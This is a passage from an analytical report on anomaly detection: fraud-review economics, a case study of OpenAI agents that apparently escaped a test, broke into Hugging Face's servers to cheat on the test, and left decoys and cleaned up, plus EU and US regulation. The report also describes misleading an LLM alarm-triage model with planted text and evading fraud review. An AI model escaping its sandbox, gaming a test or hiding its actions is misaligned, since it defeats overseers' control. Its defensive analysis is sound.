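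Another approach is to train an ensemble, a group of different detectors, and defer cases on which they disagree. The same paper compared its own rule with two methods that use ensembles less directly. In these, a single detector defers the cases it is least confident about, and the ensemble only helps set the confidence cut-off. The tests covered 34 datasets and 12 kinds of detector. When false alarms and missed anomalies carried the same penalty, the paper's rule reduced the total penalty by 19% compared with never deferring, and by more than 11% compared with either ensemble method. Its total penalty was only 0.6% above that of a version that used the true labels to choose when to defer. However, it deferred 12.9% of cases on average, far more than a bank could review.

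Agreement among detectors is also weak protection against an attacker, because a payment designed to evade one often evades others. In Carminati and colleagues' experiment with payments of €2,500, the neural network missed 85%, XGBoost 80% and logistic regression 100%. If all three had screened the same payments, at least 65% would have passed every detector without disagreement.

### When a review is worth its cost

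Neither stability nor agreement gives the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and nor does a conformal p-value. A bank with labels can estimate that probability and compare the costs of its options. Suppose a missed fraud costs €500, wrongly blocking a payment costs €10 and a review costs €3. If p is the probability of fraud and reviewers make no mistakes, the expected costs are:

- approve: 500p
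- block: 10(1 − p)
- review: 3

Approving is cheaper than reviewing when 500p < 3, that is, when p is below 0.006. Blocking is cheaper than reviewing when 10(1 − p) < 3, that is, when p is above 0.7. The bank should review payments with p between these two values. For a payment with p = 0.02, approving costs €10 on average, blocking costs €9.80 and reviewing costs €3.

This range is very different from the one the stability rule defers. Suppose 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and all of them are among the top 0.5% of scores. With a million training payments, the alarms on that top group would be stable, so the rule would not defer those payments to a person. But only one in five of them is fraudulent, and at p = 0.2 a review costs €3 while blocking costs €8.

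The lower limit depends on the size of the payment and who bears the loss. If a missed fraud costs the full amount of the payment, the limit is 3 divided by that amount in euros, which is 0.03 for €100 and 0.0006 for €5,000. The EBA found that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024. A bank that counted only its own 15% of a €500 loss, or €75, would approve everything below 0.04 instead of 0.006.

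Reviewers' mistakes matter even more. A customer who believes a scammer may assure the bank that the payment is genuine. If reviewers miss a share m of frauds, a review costs 3 + 500mp, and the range becomes

3/(500(1 − m)) < p < 7/(10 + 500m)

If reviewers catch 80% of frauds, the upper limit drops from 0.7 to about 0.06, because blocking a suspicious payment is safer than risking a mistaken approval. If they catch less than about 31%, no payment is worth reviewing.

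### When the probability is wrong

The limits are useful only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. Fraud is so rare that engineers often increase its share in the training data, which can easily break the calibration. If they raise it from 0.1% to 1%, the model overstates the odds of fraud, p/(1 − p), by a factor of about ten. A payment with a true fraud probability of 0.002 then gets 0.02, so the bank reviews it for €3 when approving it would cost €1 on average. A payment with a true probability of 0.3 gets 0.81, so the bank blocks it at an average cost of €7 instead of reviewing it for €3.

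Engineers can correct this error by dividing the odds by the same factor, but they can't easily correct one caused by a new kind of fraud. Suppose the model gives 1,000 payments a probability of 0.005, which used to be right, but a new scam has raised the true figure to 0.04. The bank approves them all and loses about €20,000, when reviewing them would have cost €3,000. It may not find out until the complaints arrive.

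Checking calibration near the lower limit takes a lot of data. If a bank finds six frauds among 1,000 payments, it would estimate the fraud probability at 0.006, with a 95% interval from about 0.002 to 0.013. With 600 frauds among 100,000 payments, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 0.0055 to 0.0065.

### Attacks on the review queue

An attacker who knows that a bank sends doubtful payments to human reviewers could flood the reviewers with them and hide a real fraud in the queue. Suppose a team can review 1,200 payments a day, 1,000 need review, and an attacker adds 2,000 more. The team would then leave 1,800 unreviewed that day.

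The bank can limit the damage from an attacker who floods its reviewers by setting a higher cost per review. If it counts a review as €8 instead of €3, it reviews payments with a fraud probability between 0.016 and 0.2, rather than between 0.006 and 0.7. The software automatically blocks payments above 0.2, so to keep reviewers busy the attacker needs payments that look mostly legitimate, which takes working cards or accounts with a plausible history. If many attempts share a device or internet address, one review may also deal with all of them. But the bank now also blocks honest customers' payments between 0.2 and 0.7 without checking them.

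Carminati and colleagues list making a detector unavailable as a possible goal for attackers, but they did not test it, and there seems to be no published measurement of how well flooding works against fraud reviewers. The proven limit on deferrals would not prevent flooding, because the proof assumes that new payments resemble the training data, and a flood of unusual payments would not.

The quieter strategy is to stay just below the review limit, much as Carminati and colleagues' attacker sent only payments that a substitute model accepted. If the probabilities stayed calibrated, the attacker would gain little, because fewer than six in 1,000 payments with an estimated fraud probability below 0.006 would be fraudulent. But the attacker can make the probabilities wrong by concentrating frauds in that range. Lower review limits for larger payments force the attacker to steal less in each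 payment, and features that add up a month of payments to the same account can reveal many small thefts.

A bank can also review a random sample of the payments it would otherwise approve. If it samples one in 1,000, a fraudster who makes 20 payments has only a 2% chance of being caught this way, so sampling is a poor deterrent, but it is much better at revealing a new pattern of fraud. With a million approved payments a day, the bank would review 1,000 of them for €3,000. If the share of fraud among approved payments rose from 0.1% to 1%, the expected number of frauds in the daily sample would rise from one to ten. If the reviewers recognised them, the bank could notice the increase within a day or two instead of waiting for customers to complain.

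Instant payments clear irrevocably within seconds, according to The Paypers' *Staying ahead of modern payment fraud*, so a reviewer can stop a fraudulent one only if the bank holds it first. A later review can still provide a label for the model, but it may be too late to recover the customer's money.

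## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: signals that were raised but not acted on in time

In July 2026, software at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected signs of an intrusion but did not call anyone in time. The failure was apparently in the step that filters alarms by whether they are worth waking someone for. A company that monitors its own servers needs this step because it may have nobody watching at the weekend, whereas a bank's fraud reviewers are already at work when a doubtful payment arrives.

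### Four and a half days in July

The intruders were AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. The AI company OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their safeguards turned off. The agents got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its solutions. In its technical report, OpenAI confirms that its models were responsible and describes their actions as unintended.

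Hugging Face later reconstructed 17,613 of the agents' actions, according to its published replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The daily counts come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Day | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 |

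Hugging Face's detector could not have picked up all of these, because the agents spent part of the time elsewhere. The reconstruction also used the agents' own logs, recovered from an outside server (SC Media, *Dead drops in public*). Rohit Hatagale of the security company SecureLayer7 estimates that the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face (*Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*).

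By 22:43 UTC on Saturday, the agents had administrator rights over several groups of internal servers. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", probably meaning Monday, or Sunday at the earliest. If it was Monday, the agents had held those rights for about a day or more before anyone responded.

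The response seems to have worked once people were involved. Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI made contact, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but found no evidence that they had tampered with public models.

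### Sorting alarms with a language model

Hugging Face credits the discovery to an anomaly-detection pipeline that uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise. The pipeline then flagged the intrusion by correlating alarms that seemed to belong to the same event.

The disclosure doesn't describe the design in detail, but in such systems the language model generally receives an alarm with nearby log entries and a record of what the account or server usually does. It then writes a short assessment and gives the alarm a severity. A separate rule determines the response to each severity level. A low-severity alarm might go on a list for the next morning, while a high-severity one sends an urgent message to the on-call person's phone.

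Triage can make a noisy detector usable. The detector in the earlier base-rate example raised 18 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. If triage kept 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, precision would rise from 1.8% to about 62%, but triage would also dismiss about two real alarms a day.

The model reads file names, commands and messages that an attacker may have written, so the attacker can try to mislead it, for example with text claiming that the activity is authorised maintenance. There seems to be no report of the agents trying this at Hugging Face, but anyone testing such a pipeline for robustness should include it in the threat model.

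Hugging Face ran into another weakness of language models when it tried to use them in its investigation to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. It says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

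A refusal during triage could be worse than one during an investigation, because the model might refuse to sort the alarms with the clearest evidence of an attack. Having the pipeline page someone whenever the model refuses would be safer than leaving the alarm without a severity.

### The detector, the ranking or the response

The most detailed public account of the failure is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July 2026, but people who summarised it disagree about what went wrong. They agree that several layers of security software raised signals. Both noze and Hatagale mention software that monitors programs as they run and a system that collects and searches security logs.

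According to noze, nothing correlated these signals during the attack. Hatagale writes that the software did combine them into a coherent sign of an attack, but did not raise its severity or page the on-call team. Fazio (2026), in *The Suspect Is New. The Doors Are Not*, agrees and adds that the software filed the combined alarm as routine. Hugging Face's statement that correlation flagged the intrusion makes their account more likely, though it does not establish when the correlation happened.

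Hugging Face needed better correlation if the signals were never combined, or a better rule for setting severity if they were combined and then ranked too low. According to all three accounts, the severity was too low, but none explains why.

Hatagale concludes that detection did not fail, which is fair because the detector did raise signals. But an alarm filed as routine is little better than no alarm until somebody reads it. The ranking seems to have failed first, which delayed the response. This was probably not the kind of alarm fatigue that hospitals report, since there is no sign that anyone at Hugging Face ignored an urgent page.

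Hugging Face says it has improved its detection and alerting so that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The mention of any day suggests weekend cover was part of the problem. But faster paging would not have helped with an alarm that the software had rated routine, so the change fixes the failure Hatagale describes only if the company also changed how it sets severity. The phrase "improved our detection" may or may not cover that.

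Hatagale says the failure delayed the response but does not say by how much. On Saturday the agents averaged about 320 actions an hour, so a response after ten minutes would have left them time for about 53 more actions, and a response after 12 hours about 3,800. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours. Even on a weekday, an alarm raised at six in the evening and read at nine the next morning would come too late to stop that work.

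OpenAI also had warnings that it did not act on in time. One of its teams noticed in late May that models under test had reached the internet, and the company has since acknowledged that early signals could have led to an earlier response. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several of these warnings. Better paging would not have been enough at OpenAI, because people there already knew about at least one of them.

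### Combining weak signals

An unusual login, a new program or a burst of traffic is rarely worth a page by itself, but together they can be strong evidence. Suppose each signal appears in 40% of the hours in which an intruder is active on a server and in 2% of normal hours. The likelihood ratio of a signal is

L = P(signal | intrusion) / P(signal | normal)

which here is 0.4/0.02 = 20. If the signals are independent, both in normal hours and during an intrusion, then

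odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₖ

Many systems add alarm scores instead. Adding the logarithms of the ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so it also assumes independence.

That assumption is often wrong. A software update can cause an unusual login, a new program and a burst of traffic all at once. After the first signal, the right ratio for the second is

P(second | first, intrusion) / P(second | first, normal)

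If the second signal follows the first in 60% of intrusions and 50% of normal cases, the ratio of these rates is only 1.2. Suppose each further signal has the same ratio, and an intruder is active in one server-hour in 10,000.

| Signals seen | Probability of an intrusion if signals are independent | Probability if they usually share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0.24% |
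| 3 | 44% | 0.29% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.34% |

A system designed as if the four signals were independent would page someone when all four appeared, with a stated confidence of 94%, and would almost always be wrong. It would calculate that all four appear together in 0.16 of every million normal server-hours, when the real number would be 2,500. After a few weeks, someone would probably lower the severity of the combined alarm, and a real intrusion could then look routine. Nobody has reported that this happened at Hugging Face.

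One remedy is to count different kinds of evidence rather than alarms. Wazuh's *incident correlation* describes security software that groups alarms involving the same machine or account at about the same time. One condition for opening an incident is that a machine shows two different attack tactics, such as stealing a password and moving to another server. Repeated alarms from the same rule do not meet this condition. Different tactics can still share an innocent cause, since an administrator doing maintenance might reset passwords and log in to many servers.

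A more direct remedy is to treat the sum as an ordinary anomaly score and set its threshold on held-out normal data. If updates often trigger all four signals together, those data will include many high sums, and the threshold will rise. The data have to cover enough separate updates, because an update that reaches 2,500 servers produces 2,500 high scores but is still only one example of an update.

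Dependence between actions also makes an intrusion easier to miss. If an intruder takes 10,000 actions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of no alarm is about one in 22,000. If the actions instead come in 1,000 groups of ten near-identical attempts, and each group as a whole has an independent 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of no alarm is 37%.

### How far one incident can be trusted as evidence

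The incident shows that a working detector can fail to protect a company if its alarms do not reach anyone. The detector's recall and false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from it. Hugging Face's disclosure does not state how many alarms the pipeline raises on a normal day, so an outsider cannot tell how much the combined alarm stood out. The incident is also public because Hugging Face discovered it, and an intrusion that no detector picked up might never become known.

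Some related activity escaped public notice for months. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. The researchers who reviewed the activity found no evidence that it led to a breach. It is not publicly known whether Hugging Face's detector raised any signals at the time.

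The intrusion is also weak evidence about adversarial robustness. The agents were trying to get the test solutions, and there is no sign that they studied Hugging Face's detector or adjusted their actions to keep its scores low, as the attackers did in the water-plant and banking experiments. Most of their actions failed, and a more careful intruder would have left fewer failed attempts to detect. They did take some care, since Hugging Face mentions decoy activity and noze lists clean-up among the last day's work. Even so, a detector that caught these agents could miss an attacker who knew its threshold.

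Outside evidence confirms parts of the intrusion. SC Media's account draws on independently collected files whose upload times cover about eight and a half hours of a roughly 108-hour campaign. OpenAI's report confirms who was responsible, and Metz and Stone report that it also describes downloads of source code, which Hugging Face's first disclosure did not mention. But the public has only Hugging Face's word for what happened inside the alarm system. The company has an obvious interest in saying that its detector worked but little reason to invent a failure to page anyone, so its admission of that failure is probably the more reliable claim.

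### Testing whether an alarm reaches a person

A company can check before an intrusion whether its alarms reach anyone. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes an approach in which teams inject artificial events to find controls that have stopped working, because a broken control looks the same as a working one until it is tested.

Hatagale suggests replaying the July actions against a company's own detectors and recording which action first sets off each one. The company should also check that the same detector raises no alarms during ordinary jobs. At Saturday's average rate, a detector that first raised an alarm at action 4,000 would have given the agents about 12 and a half hours to act. The replay would test only one recorded attack, by agents that cannot react to the defences.

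The test should continue until a person responds, and some drills should run at night and at weekends. If 20 drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A year of successful weekly drills would lower that upper limit to about 7%. The artificial events should enter as raw log entries so that the software has to set their severity. A drill that starts with an alarm already marked high-severity would skip the step that seems to have failed at Hugging Face.

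## What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks, including poisoning and evasion. The Act's high-risk rules don't cover most detectors that face active attackers, and none of the rules explicitly requires an uncertainty estimate. Hugging Face, for example, would have had no duty under the Act to test its alarm pipeline against attack, even if the high-risk rules had already applied in July 2026.

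### What Article 15 asks

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements apply to systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 15, the provider (the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name) must give it an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle.

In the EU AI Act, robustness means resilience to unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a failing lamp over a production line. Resilience to deliberate attack comes under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) therefore matches what researchers call adversarial robustness to the Act's cybersecurity requirement rather than its robustness requirement.

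Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". Researchers have tried the first and third on water plants and on detectors that retrain. Pre-trained components matter for detectors such as PatchCore, which relies on a network that somebody else trained. Confidentiality attacks extract information about the model or its training data, which could help an attacker build a copy to practise on. Nolte and colleagues found no established meaning for "model flaws" in machine learning.

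The provider has to include measures against these attacks only "where appropriate". Nolte and colleagues read this as a duty to assess the training data, the pre-trained parts, the model and its inputs separately. On that reading, a provider that leaves out a defence must still do the assessment. For example, the maker of a pressure monitor that never retrains could reasonably omit defences against slow poisoning after installation, but would still have to consider whether someone could have tampered with the recordings it was trained on.

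Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum recall under attack and doesn't specify how strong an attack the system must withstand. The Act also accepts that some risk will remain. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares this approach to a rule from safety engineering, under which a manufacturer keeps reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A manufacturer could use this rule to argue against adversarial training that makes a detector much worse at finding ordinary defects.

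The Act may be stricter about accidents than about attacks. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attackers. Nolte and colleagues suggest that providers have more control over accidents, which would justify the difference. The wording is weak evidence of a stricter standard, because "as resilient as possible" also limits the provider's duty to what is possible.

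Providers can choose how to measure accuracy, and a bad choice can hide a complete failure. When attacks are rare, a detector that misses every attack can still classify nearly all events correctly. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under some metrics than others, and they want standards and guidelines on how providers should choose them.

Article 15(4) also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. It requires providers of systems that keep learning after they go on sale to reduce the risk of biased outputs. A detector that retrains on everything it didn't flag has a feedback loop, since each missed attack becomes part of its normal data. The provision is aimed at bias rather than poisoning, but quarantining new training data would address both.

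For robustness, the Act requires both technical and organisational measures, but its cybersecurity paragraph mentions only technical solutions. This omission is odd given how detectors fail in practice, because reviewing training data and making sure that someone answers an alarm are largely organisational tasks. Nolte and colleagues note that the gap matters less because organisations using a high-risk system must take both kinds of measures to follow its instructions.

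### When the rules start, and the draft standard

The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, such as critical infrastructure and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. Both dates were postponed partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

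Many existing detectors may remain exempt from the rules for years. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that systems already in service before these dates are covered by the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Routine retraining presumably doesn't count as such a change, though it can alter a detector's behaviour considerably. Mondaq adds that it is unclear how this applies to public authorities.

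The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18282 to turn Article 15(5) into specific steps. The draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack that the Act names. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, lists 7 May 2026 as the date the draft went to national standards bodies for comment and 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

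The most useful addition is a chapter on testing, with separate clauses on resistance to poisoning and on adversarial testing, including which attacks are relevant and what the attacker knows. A provider would therefore have to write down much of a threat model, which Article 15 does not explicitly require. Another clause covers which events in a system's life trigger a new test, and retraining would be an obvious candidate.

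A test against evasion means little unless someone decides how far recall may fall, and at what false-alarm rate. The clause on acceptance criteria in CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), takes up only part of a page, so it is unlikely to set figures for particular kinds of detector. The draft's introduction also allows providers to use alternative measures when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as they justify them in the technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense for a standard that has to cover every kind of AI system, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reviews the documents.

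The draft defines model evasion broadly enough to cover industrial attacks. The term includes any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, such as replacing four sensor readings with any values from their normal range. The draft's definition of an adversarial example does not cover that attack, because it requires the change to the input to be small, as it is in a slightly altered photograph.

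The standard will take full legal effect only after the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. Providers who follow a harmonised standard published there get a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume their systems meet the requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament, only one standard for high-risk systems had been published there by October 2026, and it concerns quality management.

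### Which detectors the Act covers

Some detectors may not count as AI under the Act, which defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from inputs. Nolte and colleagues exclude systems that follow rules written by human experts. A power grid's residual test uses equations that engineers wrote, so it probably falls outside the Act, even though it has a well-known blind spot. A bedside alarm that sounds when a heart rate passes 130 almost certainly falls outside it too.

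Whether the EU AI Act covers a detector that learns from data depends on the detector's purpose. Point 2 of Annex III lists AI systems used as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect physical integrity and distinguishes them from components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that the user must be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. The guidelines are a consultation draft and could change.

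| Detector that learns from data | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Water-pressure monitor | Yes, if it is a safety component and a designated critical entity uses it | It directly protects the water supply |
| Network intrusion detector | No | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Payment-fraud detector | No | It doesn't assess creditworthiness |
| Hospital monitor | Yes, if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it | It is part of a regulated product |
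| Camera that looks for scratches | Usually not | It isn't on the list and has no safety function |

Suppose a water company uses a learned model to detect dangerous pressure in its pipes. The European Commission's guidelines give pressure monitoring as an example of a high-risk use of AI. But the classification also depends on whether a backup system could prevent the damage, so an independent relief valve on the same pipe might take the monitor out of the high-risk class. Neither point would matter for an identical monitor at a small water company that its government hasn't designated as critical.

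The same company's network intrusion detector is not classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, describes a system that monitors a grid's communication networks for suspicious traffic and alerts security staff. The Commission excludes it because its only purpose is cybersecurity. A cloud provider's intrusion detector would be excluded for the same reason, even though cloud computing is on the list of critical digital infrastructure.

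Payment-fraud detectors fall outside Annex III for a different reason. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or assign them credit scores, except systems that detect financial fraud. A system that only decides whether a €900 transfer looks suspicious does neither, so it would be outside even without the exception. The exception matters more for a lender that uses a system to check loan applications for forged documents. It applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, but the lender may then use the output in a credit decision. Point 5(c), on life and health insurance, has no such exception.

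The line between high-risk and exempt systems is least clear for detectors that look for attacks on physical equipment. Under the draft guidelines, a component designed solely to prevent damage by third parties isn't a safety component. A supplier who sells an autoencoder only to catch attackers at a water plant could therefore argue that the autoencoder is exempt, although the same autoencoder would be high-risk if sold to find leaks and broken pumps. Yet the European Commission lists cameras and radar used to guard the perimeter of electricity infrastructure as high-risk, even though their main purpose is presumably to keep third parties out.

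The Commission's examples also treat some anomaly detectors in electricity grids as high-risk and others as not. A system that looks for anomalies in operating data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. A nearly identical system isn't high-risk if it passes anomalies to a human operator to check. But supporting a decision usually means that a human operator checks the result, and elsewhere in the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change a system's classification. A grid operator would have trouble telling from these examples whether its detector is high-risk.

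### Whether the duties fall where attackers are active

Laws and standards mostly do not require deployed anomaly detectors to withstand adversarial attacks or report uncertainty. Attackers target payment systems and computer networks every day, but the detectors that protect them fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Those rules can cover pressure monitors and hospital monitors, although documented attempts to fool either are much harder to find.

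The mismatch arises because the high-risk list is meant to rank systems by the harm they could do rather than by how often someone attacks them. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, legislators included safety components because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt social and economic activity. They included credit scoring because it can decide who gets a loan, housing or a telephone, and can discriminate. The Commission also defends the short list as a way to spare most AI systems unnecessary burdens.

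This is a reasonable way to write a product-safety law. A burst pipe can hurt people whether an attacker or a software fault caused the detector to miss it. A missed intrusion is usually less direct a threat, because the intruder still has to do something dangerous before anyone is hurt. But that argument is weaker for a power plant or a water company, where one successful intrusion could let an attacker damage equipment and hide the evidence from the safety monitor.

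There is also a case for regulating companies that already lose money when their detectors fail. Nolte and colleagues report that when the Commission proposed the Act, it accepted in its impact assessment that companies have to make products that work anyway, but kept the accuracy and robustness requirements so that substandard companies would improve. The same reasoning applies to banks, particularly since their customers bear most of the losses from fraudulent transfers.

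Detectors outside the high-risk class may still fall under security law. The EU's NIS2 directive requires many important organisations to manage cybersecurity risks, and the EU's DORA regulation does the same for the financial sector. But these laws mainly concern the security of the organisation and its computer systems, and a bank with well-protected servers could still run a fraud model that criminals can easily evade.

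Some of the Act's requirements may spread through contracts. The Commission notes that a critical organisation can demand compliance from suppliers without revealing its official status, and suppliers may prefer to build one version for everyone. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, can also apply to AI systems that aren't high-risk. A bank could therefore ask a supplier to test a fraud detector under the draft, even though no law requires either of them to use it.

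### Accuracy must be declared, but not its uncertainty

Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. Neither article mentions a confidence interval, a calibrated probability or any other measure of uncertainty.

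If a hospital monitor detected all 12 emergencies in a test, its maker could therefore declare a recall of 100% without stating in the instructions that the true figure could be as low as 74%. A reviewer might ask how many cases were in the test, but Articles 13 and 15 set no minimum.

Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge of a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it, and they must stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it. A regulator could argue that nobody can properly interpret an alarm without knowing how often such alarms are real. That reading would be sensible, but the article's wording is general, and a provider could answer that an explanation of the score and a button to dismiss the alarm are enough.

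The Act requires consistent performance but doesn't define "consistent". Nolte and colleagues suggest it could mean that a metric varies little over time. Under that interpretation, a provider who measured the false-alarm rate every month would notice many kinds of distribution shift. But a detector that missed 90% of anomalies every month would also count as consistent, so low variation doesn't guarantee good performance.

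### Two American approaches

The US grid standard CIP-015-1 requires anomaly detection in the kind of network that the AI Act's high-risk rules leave out. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation wrote the standard, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved it in June 2025. It applies to the control systems that matter most to the bulk power grid. Control centres have until October 2028 to comply, and other sites have until October 2030. The Commission also ordered that the standard be extended to cover some access-control systems outside the protected network.

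CIP-015-1 requires a grid operator to collect data on traffic inside its protected networks, detect anomalous activity, and evaluate that activity to decide what to do next. The operator must also keep the relevant data and protect it from unauthorised deletion or changes. The standard requires evaluation, the step that seems to have failed at Hugging Face, but sets no deadline in minutes or hours.

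CIP-015-1 does not require anyone to test the detector against evasion or poisoning. It sets no minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate and does not require uncertainty estimates. An operator could therefore comply with a detector that an informed intruder can easily avoid. The requirement to monitor the network still addresses a more basic problem, because an intruder in an unmonitored network has no detector to evade. This monitoring covers network traffic rather than the physics of the grid, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal false meter readings that arrive from the right device in the right format.

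In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what manufacturers should include when they apply to sell an AI-enabled medical device. The draft lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to consider. It recommends security testing suited to the model, including penetration tests and deliberately malformed inputs. Those tests can reveal ways to break into a monitor or crash it, but they don't necessarily measure how much recall falls when someone carefully alters a patient's readings.

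The FDA's draft goes further than the AI Act on uncertainty. It calls for manufacturers to report performance with confidence intervals and to give separate results for relevant patient groups. A manufacturer whose device detected 12 out of 12 emergencies would then report a wide interval, because 12 cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. The interval applies only to the overall rate, so a nurse still could not use it to judge how likely a particular alarm is to be real. FDA guidance also doesn't bind manufacturers, who may use another approach if it satisfies the law. The binding law, in force since 2023, requires makers of internet-capable devices to provide reasonable assurance that their products are secure, but it sets no test for the detector inside.

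## What evidence would justify a requirement

A law requiring adversarial robustness would impose costs on every operator it covered, so legislators would first need evidence that attackers are likely to defeat the detectors without it. Most published attacks come from laboratories, and researchers disagree about how much they reveal about real attackers.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

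Many laboratory attacks, including PGD, use the detector's gradient, which shows how to change each input value to lower the anomaly score fastest. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) that attackers outside the laboratory seldom use gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no real incident that involved them.

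The researchers also got data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. The researchers chose 100 evasive pages and tried to work out what had confused the detector. According to the counts reprinted in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), 25 pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo and 20 used cropping, all of which are decades-old tricks.

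This sample is poor evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare, because it came from pages the detector was uncertain about. A gradient attack that worked well would make the detector confidently score a page as harmless, so no expert would see it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't yet prove their claim.

There is better evidence that attackers can succeed without gradients. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

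Work on network intrusion detectors suggests the same conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and usually can't query it, and considers simple, blind changes to the traffic more practical. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that detectors that change over time are especially hard to evade, although retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison them.

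But an attacker can search for weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one. The simulated fraudster who tested payments on a substitute model didn't need gradients either. However, such searches may work less well outside the laboratory. Some research papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks directly on cloud services and found them less effective than in research papers.

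AI agents probably make trial and error faster and cheaper. The agents at Hugging Face continued through thousands of failed actions, which would have been slow and expensive for a human team. There seems to be no published measurement of how much AI tools have reduced the time and money needed to evade an anomaly detector.

### What incident records and surveys leave out

MITRE ATLAS, the non-profit research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is a common source for claims about real attacks. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 26 attack scenarios in it for 2016 to 2024, or about three a year. Fraudsters alone presumably evade banks' detectors far more often than that.

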